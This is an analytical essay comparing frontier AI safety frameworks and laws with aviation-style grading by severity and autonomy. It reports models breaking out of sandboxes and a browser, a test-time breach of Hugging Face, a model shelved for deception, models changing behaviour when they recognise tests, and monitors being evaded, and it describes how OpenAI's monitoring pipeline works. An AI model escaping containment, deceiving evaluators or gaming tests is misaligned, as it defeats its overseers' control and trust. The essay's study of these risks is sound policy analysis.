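Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds. The last column states what Anthropic thinks any frontier developer should be able to argue convincingly once its models cross each threshold.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What the developer should show |
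|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause one, whether they use the model or steal it |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the few leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | The same for well-resourced attackers |
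| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research and development | Replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams | Neither states nor company insiders get significant help towards a catastrophe, and the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself |

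The third threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act autonomously and deceptively. Because the threshold depends on reliance and access as well as capability, a company could take the same model across it by giving the model more access. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

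The required argument also becomes more demanding as the risk grows. When sabotage is merely plausible, a developer might show that the model isn't capable enough to get away with it. Later, the developer would probably need internal monitoring, restrictions on what the model can change, and evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive. For the second and fourth thresholds, Anthropic suggests security near Level 4 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale. That level should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers.

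Anthropic defines the fourth threshold most precisely. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, so in a year at double speed it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

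In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace of progress does not count as acceleration, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if research became so hard that people alone would make a third of the usual progress, and AI tools tripled what they achieved, the pace would stay the same even though AI accounted for most of it. Anthropic argues that such a trend may well continue without speeding up. That is reasonable if research keeps getting harder as fast as the tools improve, but this is not guaranteed. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

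### From required safeguards to published arguments

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy looked more like a table of assurance levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version matched capability levels to sets of required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place in time.

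In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stopped using AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to specify what future models will need, because the company had found lists of controls too rigid. Anthropic still uses the term for its present safeguards. ASL-3 protections, for example, include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and payments to outsiders who find weaknesses.

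The rewrite also weakened the commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include the arguments in the table, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It does promise to delay if it has a significant lead with a model past the fourth threshold, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The concern about competitors is realistic, but any developer, including one with weak protections, can make the same argument.

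Anthropic sets out its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report's structure resembles the assurance arguments that ISO/PAS 8800 requires for cars. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but this review would be unlikely to count as independent verification in aviation.

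The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

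A report must have outside review if it covers a model past the fourth threshold and its public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their criticisms but cannot block a release. A separate annual third-party review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

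### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each of three categories.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training to create known threats | Helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
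| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by delivering a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at OpenAI's High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement and Anthropic's fourth threshold concern much the same danger, but OpenAI's requires progress to be five times as fast and Anthropic's twice as fast, against different baselines.

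The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had four levels, from low to critical. Under it, OpenAI said it would release no model that presented more than a medium risk, according to Fortune (2025). The 2025 version removed the lower two levels and allows models rated High to be released with sufficient safeguards. It also dropped persuasion from the categories. For the framework to cover a capability, the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible, according to The Decoder.

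OpenAI's staff document the evidence in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI first used the Critical level for Astra, a model with advanced hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

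The evidence for the rating came from benchmarks and an expert-led assessment. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. In the expert-led assessment, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer the browser was running on.

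The evidence for the safeguards is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten against Astra would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). For this reason, OpenAI adds classifiers and monitors risky accounts more closely, so the whole system should do considerably better than the model alone.

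OpenAI also tested whether Astra would try to break into surrounding systems when it could not solve a task. Astra never did, while Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of these tests. By the earlier rule for failure-free testing, showing that Astra's true rate is below 1% would take about 300 such trials with no attempts.

The framework does not state how low these rates must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's staff can therefore know from a tier that a model needs protection against misuse without knowing how strong the proof must be.

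OpenAI has said it will revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treated full safety cases, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants, as a distant aim. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further protection against misuse for external use.

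### Google DeepMind's two kinds of level

The main grades in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The domains include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research.

In 2026, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* added a lower grade, called Tracked Capability Levels, which triggers a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. OpenAI, by contrast, removed its lower levels in 2025. A lower grade gives a developer time to prepare safeguards, provided that capabilities do not jump past it between tests.

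For misuse risks, the update also raised the security standard from RAND's Level 2 to "Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Level 2+ is still well below the Level 4 that Anthropic suggests for novel weapons, although the two companies' thresholds do not match exactly.

When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must approve the case before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The company brings in external parties "where required or appropriate", so it largely decides when outsiders check its work.

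### Legal tiers based on computing power

The EU and California both start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training begins, but has to test for dangerous capabilities afterwards. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about

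6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This model would be just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and far below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its capabilities and number of users. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which depend on how people use the system.

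The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Its safety chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Compute determines which models the rules cover, but providers define their own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and state which safeguards each tier needs. Before releasing a model, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying the decision. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find anyone qualified.

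California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish certain information about it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework with their own capability thresholds and safeguards, so a smaller company with an equally dangerous model does not need one.

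SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by severity, as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the law does not require more proof as the possible harm increases. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but do not have to hire any. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own frameworks.

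This gives a company's promises some legal force, but the company chooses which document to put them in. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to California and EU requirements.

| Scheme | Basis of the grade | Trigger | Required evidence | Outside checking |
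|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability; for misalignment, also reliance, access and autonomy | Four thresholds | Risk Reports that argue how large the remaining risk is | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on models past the fourth threshold, or at the trust's request |
| OpenAI | Capability | High or Critical in one of three categories | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Used when the company considers it appropriate |
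| Google DeepMind | Capability | Tracked or Critical Capability Level | Risk assessment, and a safety case at critical levels | "Where required or appropriate" |
| EU AI Act and Code | Compute first, then capability tiers that the provider defines | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluations, risk reduction and a report to the AI Office | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
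| California SB 53 | Compute, plus company revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million | Published framework, model reports and incident reports | Developers describe it but need not arrange it |

None of these schemes has a general scale for autonomy like EASA's AI levels. Some definitions include autonomy, such as OpenAI's Critical level for attacks without human intervention, but they describe what a model can do, regardless of how much authority its users have given it.

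### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold nobody could rule out

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for weapons assistance, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, participants drafting plans to acquire biological weapons scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as those with only the internet.

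Since October 2024, Anthropic's rules had required the company to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. When its staff could not make that case for Opus 4, they applied the stricter safeguards and continued to study the model. Under a similar EASA rule, an applicant who is unsure which AI level applies assumes the higher one.

Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. Previously, ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders working for states, and the change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the main danger came from many users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model hardly affected the risk. This may well be right, but ASL-3 required somewhat less security when Anthropic first applied it than it had two weeks earlier.

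By February 2026, Anthropic faced similar uncertainty about automated research. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the relevant threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. The company still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, so it produced much of the evidence the higher tier required without placing the model in that tier.

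### A model that failed its alignment tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. The reports attribute the decision to these results, not to the model reaching a new capability tier.

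This differs from the earlier decision about Astra. OpenAI gave that model the highest cyber rating and still judged it safe to release with safeguards, partly because it behaved well in tests. Because a capability tier measures only what a model could do, two models in the same tier can differ greatly in how often they ignore a restriction. Alignment tests measure that kind of tendency.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of behaviour in training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke misbehaviour. The results are often comparisons between models. For example, when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is an improvement, but an outsider cannot tell from it whether the remaining rate is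 acceptable. An aviation applicant would have to compare the rate with a limit set in advance.

Anthropic has also held models back without waiting for a tier to require it. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. Earlier that month, Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The policy leaves the company free to decide when to pause and when to resume.

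### Monitoring every run above a capability line

OpenAI adopted a broader safeguard after some of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI already had this safeguard but reserved it for work it considered riskier. As with MCAS, the design lacked a stronger protection because the initial estimate of the danger was too low.

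In August, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In October, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

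The trigger is a comparison with a particular model, so staff do not have to decide whether a new model is High or Critical in any category. They do have to estimate the new model's capability, which increases during the training they need to monitor. A cautious developer would therefore start monitoring well before the model is likely to reach the threshold.

The system first runs simple detectors on the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to an AI reviewer. More thorough automated investigators then examine the model's actions and reasoning, and people respond to serious alerts. Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most urgent kind was false. An agent that acts every three seconds could take 600 actions in that time, so isolation from the internet and other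 systems still matters.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, which gives the company a financial reason to monitor only its most capable models. However, it has since extended monitoring, which by mid-November covered all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

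*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an external test of an earlier version of the system. Rein and Kaufman examined it for three weeks from 21 July, with access to OpenAI's code and staff, and found several new weaknesses.

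## Could grading by criticality and autonomy work for frontier AI?

Grading could probably work for many particular uses of a frontier model, though not for the model as a whole. In an aircraft, assurance levels apply to functions, and the same type of processor can serve a reading light or the flight controls. A frontier model is like the processor because it has no fixed function.

### What grading depends on

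Grading in vehicles relies on five conditions: a named function, agreed severity classes, bounded operating conditions, checkable objectives, and a grade that a company cannot choose for its own convenience. A general-purpose model meets none of these fully, but a particular use of it can meet several.

Pai's sign detector has a specific function, so engineers can list what happens if it misses a sign or reports one that isn't there. Nobody can write such a list for a model that people can ask for anything, but a company that deploys the model can at least state what it is for. In its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Bureau Veritas, a French company that certifies ships, asks for a system's tasks, intended domain, limits and foreseeable misuses. An insurer could write this down for a model that sorts claims by urgency. For a general chatbot, the tasks would be close to "answer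 anything", and the list of misuses would be open-ended.

The severity classes would need extending. Aviation's worst class ranges from two deaths to the loss of a full airliner. That range is workable because an aircraft carries a limited number of people, but for frontier AI the same class would have to include both an accident that kills two people and an epidemic started with a model's help. Rates per hour also assume a fleet of a certain size. The 10,000 airliners in the earlier example fly 30 million hours a year, whereas a million copies of an agent running constantly would run for 8.8 billion. At aviation's limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours, those agents could cause about nine a year.

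Operating conditions are also hard to bound. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance for the US Department of Defense as grounds for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". A language model accepts any text, and users keep inventing new kinds, so engineers cannot divide its inputs into hypercubes and test each one. They can set firmer limits on what the model can affect, such as which files it can change, which programs it can run and whether it can reach the internet. For a frontier model, a list of permissions may be the nearest practical equivalent of an operational design domain, though it bounds the harm only as long as the model cannot get around it.

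An objective can be checked only if it is clear what counts as a failure. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that requirements for AI are typically high-level, so there is often no clear definition of failure. It is clear when a detector has missed a sign, but two experts could disagree about whether a summary of a maintenance log left out something important.

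Narrower tasks are easier to check. Tan divided the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, into 17 units of work and chose a form of checking for each. An AI system wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry, and the result passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Conventional tools calculated the stresses, which looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise enough, so under Tan's procedure that question went to an engineer. Tan therefore sets assurance for each unit of work, and the same AI system can be suitable for one unit and excluded from another.

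An aircraft manufacturer proposes its own classifications, but a regulator has to accept them. That check against grading for commercial convenience failed with MCAS. Frontier developers, by contrast, set most of their own grades and can revise them shortly before a release, as Anthropic did with its security standard in 2025. Higher costs would increase the temptation to choose convenient grades. Cox (2024), in *AI-DAL*, cites an estimate that safety-critical software can cost 20 to 30 times as much as ordinary software, and warns that imposing such requirements hastily would encourage companies to game them.

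### One model in three uses

Suppose a developer uses one model in three ways. The grades below use aviation's severity classes and EASA's AI levels. They cover accidents and unwanted behaviour by the model, but not yet deliberate misuse.

As a chatbot without tools, the model answers questions from the public but cannot browse, run programs or send messages. Someone might follow its wrong advice about a medicine and die. Aviation classifies failures that seriously injure or kill a few people as "hazardous". The chatbot helps users decide but takes no action, so it belongs at Level 1B.

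As a coding agent, the model edits an online shop's software, runs the tests and proposes changes, which an engineer must approve before they go live. A bad change might expose customers' payment details, which is roughly a major failure, although aviation's classes do not cover financial harm. The agent is at Level 2A because the engineer can check and stop everything it does. That grade would be hard to defend if the agent proposed 200 changes a day and each took ten minutes to review, because a day's changes would take one engineer about 33 hours.

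The severity would change if the agent worked on software for an insulin pump. Tan explains that in aviation, the qualification a software tool needs under DO-330 already depends on its potential effect on the development process and on the level of the software it supports. A regulator could treat a coding agent similarly.

As an internal research agent, the model runs experiments inside the company for days at a time. It can start training runs and change the code that trains the next model, while staff respond to alerts. If it planted a flaw in the next model, or in the tests that should find the flaw, the effects could reach every user of that model. The severity is catastrophic and the authority is Level 3A. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic likewise considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely in external use than in internal use.

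| Use | Plausible accident | Severity | AI level | Where the effort would go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Fatal advice about a medicine | Hazardous | 1B | Accuracy on health questions and referral to professionals |
| Coding agent for an online shop | Exposure of payment details | Major | 2A | Review of changes and limits on access to customer data |
| Internal research agent | A hidden flaw in the next model | Catastrophic | 3A | Isolation, monitoring and independent checks of its work |

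Ranking the uses by severity gives a different order than ranking them by authority. The chatbot could do more harm than the shop's coding agent but has less authority. The two also need different protection, since better factual accuracy helps the chatbot's users, while the shop mainly needs someone with enough time to read the agent's changes.

A single capability tier gives all three uses the same grade because they share a model. A developer that chooses safeguards for the research agent will spend heavily on monitoring a chatbot that cannot act. If it chooses them for the chatbot, it may rely on filters for dangerous questions, which do little about an agent that edits training code. Developers already recognise part of this problem. OpenAI now arranges some safeguards by stage of use, and Anthropic's threshold for misalignment accounts for reliance and access.

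For deliberate misuse and theft, though, a capability tier works better than the table, because these dangers depend mainly on what the model can do. A chatbot with no tools and little authority could still help someone make a chemical weapon, since the user carries out the plan. A thief who copies the model's weights can connect them to any tools. Grades for each use would therefore have to supplement the tiers.

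The grades would also need frequent revision. An aircraft manufacturer takes months or years to connect a warning system to the brakes, while a company can connect a chatbot to a mailbox in an afternoon. The chatbot can then delete or send messages, so its 1B grade no longer applies.

### Three attempts at transfer

Cox's AI-DAL adapts aviation's five levels to the security of AI systems. It replaces the aircraft, crew and passengers with three things a failure could damage: the larger systems the AI belongs to, the organisation that runs it, and people or society. Cox includes the organisation partly to cover companies whose collapse would hurt many others even if their AI application looks harmless.

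| AI-DAL | Effect of failure |
|---|---|
| A | Any physical harm to people, or mass disruption such as legal or financial collapse |
| B | Significant economic, social or emotional harm, or failure of a mission-critical system |
| C | Economic, social or emotional harm at any scale, or failure of the organisation |
| D | Inconvenience to users, or costs to the organisation such as recovery from an incident |
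| E | No impact |

Under this scheme, the chatbot gets an A because bad medical advice can cause physical harm. The research agent also gets an A, and the shop's coding agent gets a B or a C, depending on what counts as "significant". Cox deliberately ignores how likely a failure is and has no scale for authority, so a chatbot that only answers questions gets the same grade as an agent that can change the next model. Cox proposes a certification plan and documents showing compliance, but leaves the requirements for each level to later work. In aviation, a DAL is effective mainly because it comes with a list of objectives.

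Unlike AI-DAL, Bureau Veritas has an autonomy scale. It defines five degrees of automation, from A0, where people control everything, to A4, where the system informs the operator only in an emergency. It also defines four degrees of human oversight, from H1, where a person initiates each action, to H4, where people intervene only after an incident. A matrix shows which degrees of automation and oversight are compatible. The provider assigns a pair to each task, so one system can have several grades.

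Even simple tasks are hard to place on these scales. Bureau Veritas grades an example system that predicts when a ship will need maintenance and makes recommendations as A0, although its own definition of A1 covers forecasts and recommendations. Severity has a smaller role. Providers should rate it as low, medium or high "if possible", but the rating does not determine which objectives apply. The guidance also excludes language models, so it does not apply to any of the three uses above.

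Adelard does consider language models, for example to help operators find information about a nuclear plant. It has four levels of autonomy:

- **information**, where the system supports a decision without suggesting one;
- **advice**, where an operator must actively accept any suggested action;
- **limited control**, where the system might adjust one setting up to a fixed limit, and an operator can veto it;
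- **full autonomy**, where the system plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems.

These levels illustrate how hard a system would be to justify, and do not trigger fixed requirements. Difficulty also varies within a level. Adelard expects a tool that retrieves documents to be fairly straightforward to justify and one that summarises them to be substantially harder, though both only provide information. It advises researchers to develop and try out assurance methods for levels up to limited control before they tackle full autonomy.

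According to a published summary of EASA's 2026 draft, the guidance covers AI for specific jobs and treats artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do any job, as beyond what can "presently be certified". Some frontier models could still be used in aviation, because the draft would also allow off-the-shelf language models under strict limits on criticality. A language model that transcribes a controller's instructions has a specific job, even if it could do many others. The distinction supports grading the use, provided the manufacturer can show that the model's other abilities won't interfere with it.

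### What transfer could gain

The first argument for grading frontier AI this way is cost. Suppose the most rigorous assurance costs 20 times as much as ordinary development, and one use in 20 needs it. Applying it to every use would multiply the total cost by 20, while applying it only where needed would roughly double it. Companies and regulators would be much more likely to accept the smaller increase, and scarce specialists could spend their time on the research agent.

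A separate grade for authority would also reward a protection that is easy to apply. If a coding agent can release its own changes, the company can withdraw that permission and require an engineer's approval again the same day, without retraining anything. A grade based only on capability would not change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) gives a reason to use both scales: the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task.

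The third advantage is that grading can limit use until experience accumulates, as EASA's limit on criticality does. Companies could at first let agents release changes only to software whose failure would do little harm. By the earlier rule for failure-free testing, 30,000 independent changes without a serious fault would support a claim that the rate of serious faults is below one in 10,000. A large company might accumulate that many changes in weeks.

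But developers replace their models every few months, and the record of the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one. A cap works best in aviation because a certified component stays the same for years. For frontier models, a regulator might have to lower the cap again with each major release, and customers who depended on the agents would resist.

### Open-ended functions and the top grade

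Adelard supplies much of the argument against transfer. Hazard analysis needs a complete list of failures, and nobody can produce one for a model whose designers never specified its behaviour. Autonomy makes the list longer, because an agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of ten steps can follow about 10 trillion different sequences. Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the AI component itself, and would instead justify the system around it.

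Cox avoids the long list by considering only the effects of a total failure, whatever caused it. A company can then assign a grade without understanding the model, but its engineers can't use the grade to decide what to check. Tan's division of the work into separately checked units is more useful to them.

This suits the analysis of a wing spar, because engineers already know its steps. It suits a research agent less well, because the agent is useful largely because nobody has to plan its steps in advance. The company could still set separate permissions for the agent, giving it free access to a test computer, requiring approval for large training runs and blocking access to the code that monitors it. Those limits apply whatever steps the agent chooses.

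Grading would also stop helping to direct assurance effort if nearly every use ended up in the top grade. Cox acknowledges that a realistic worst-case analysis may put a number of widely used AI applications in the category of harm to society as a whole.

Carmakers avoid this by asking how an accident would happen. A radio could distract a driver into a fatal crash, but drivers can generally control that situation, so the radio does not need ASIL D. The same reasoning would lower the grade of a chatbot whose users have the time and knowledge to check its answers. It would also keep the shop's coding agent out of the top grade, because a program that edits product pages could not credibly cause a national disaster unless it got around its permissions.

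A model that is good at hacking can pose a credible risk of escape. Astra broke out of a well-defended browser during OpenAI's tests, so a browser's protections would be a weak reason to give a use of Astra a low grade. The severity assessment therefore has to take the model's capability into account. When a new model can defeat a type of containment, every use that relied on that containment needs a new grade, even if the function and the permissions have not changed.

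### Models that recognise a test

A grade is only useful if the evidence behind it predicts behaviour in service. A sign detector does not consider whether an image comes from a test set or an airport, but frontier models often consider whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test by UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96% of runs, according to a December Chinese news article on the institute's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

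The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the question, not how often it concluded that it was in a test or changed its behaviour as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that developers should publish the size and direction of that change. Anthropic had reported that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse.

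A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

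If a similar gap existed between tests and real use, more testing would not close it. With 10,000 runs, a developer could measure the 7% rate to within about half a percentage point and still misjudge the rate in real use by a factor of five. In Pai's formula, the failure rate depends on how often each input occurs, and a model that recognises tests detects a feature that is common in test inputs and rare in real ones.

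Car regulators have faced a deliberate version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test, and researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Training can produce the same pattern in a frontier model without anyone programming it, so asking the developer whether such a rule exists may not help.

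Defenders of testing have a partial reply. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In replays, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

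By their argument, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. A company could reasonably raise a grade or withhold permissions because of bad results, while treating good results as weak grounds for lowering a grade. The EU's Code of Practice allows for some of this uncertainty. As Apollo Research (2026) explains, it requires providers to guard against models that deceive evaluators or deliberately underperform, and to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The size of that margin is hard to set because it could differ greatly between models. peralice's result would justify a factor of about five for Fable 5.2 but almost no margin for the version before it, so evaluators would have to measure the effect again for each model.

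Evidence from real use avoids some of the difficulty, as it did with diesel cars. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends keeping that reasoning readable. It also notes that developers have used models to help debug the systems that evaluate those same models. In aviation, this would raise an obvious question about independence.

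Monitoring is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. UK AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (isolated computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

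Those figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed about one time in six. The developers' usual safeguards were off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions, and UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

Limits on a model's authority depend less than test results do on how the model behaves when it knows it is being watched. An agent with no password for the payment system cannot log in with one, whether or not it suspects a test. This is a reason to grade by authority rather than by tested behaviour, at least for models that cannot get around the limits. A developer still has to find out whether a model can get around them, and the model might hide that ability during a test.

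### Grading the tests themselves

In aviation, most of the danger to the public begins when an aircraft enters service, although regulators also restrict where an uncertified one may fly. But a frontier model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI was only testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they were not acting on any customer's request.

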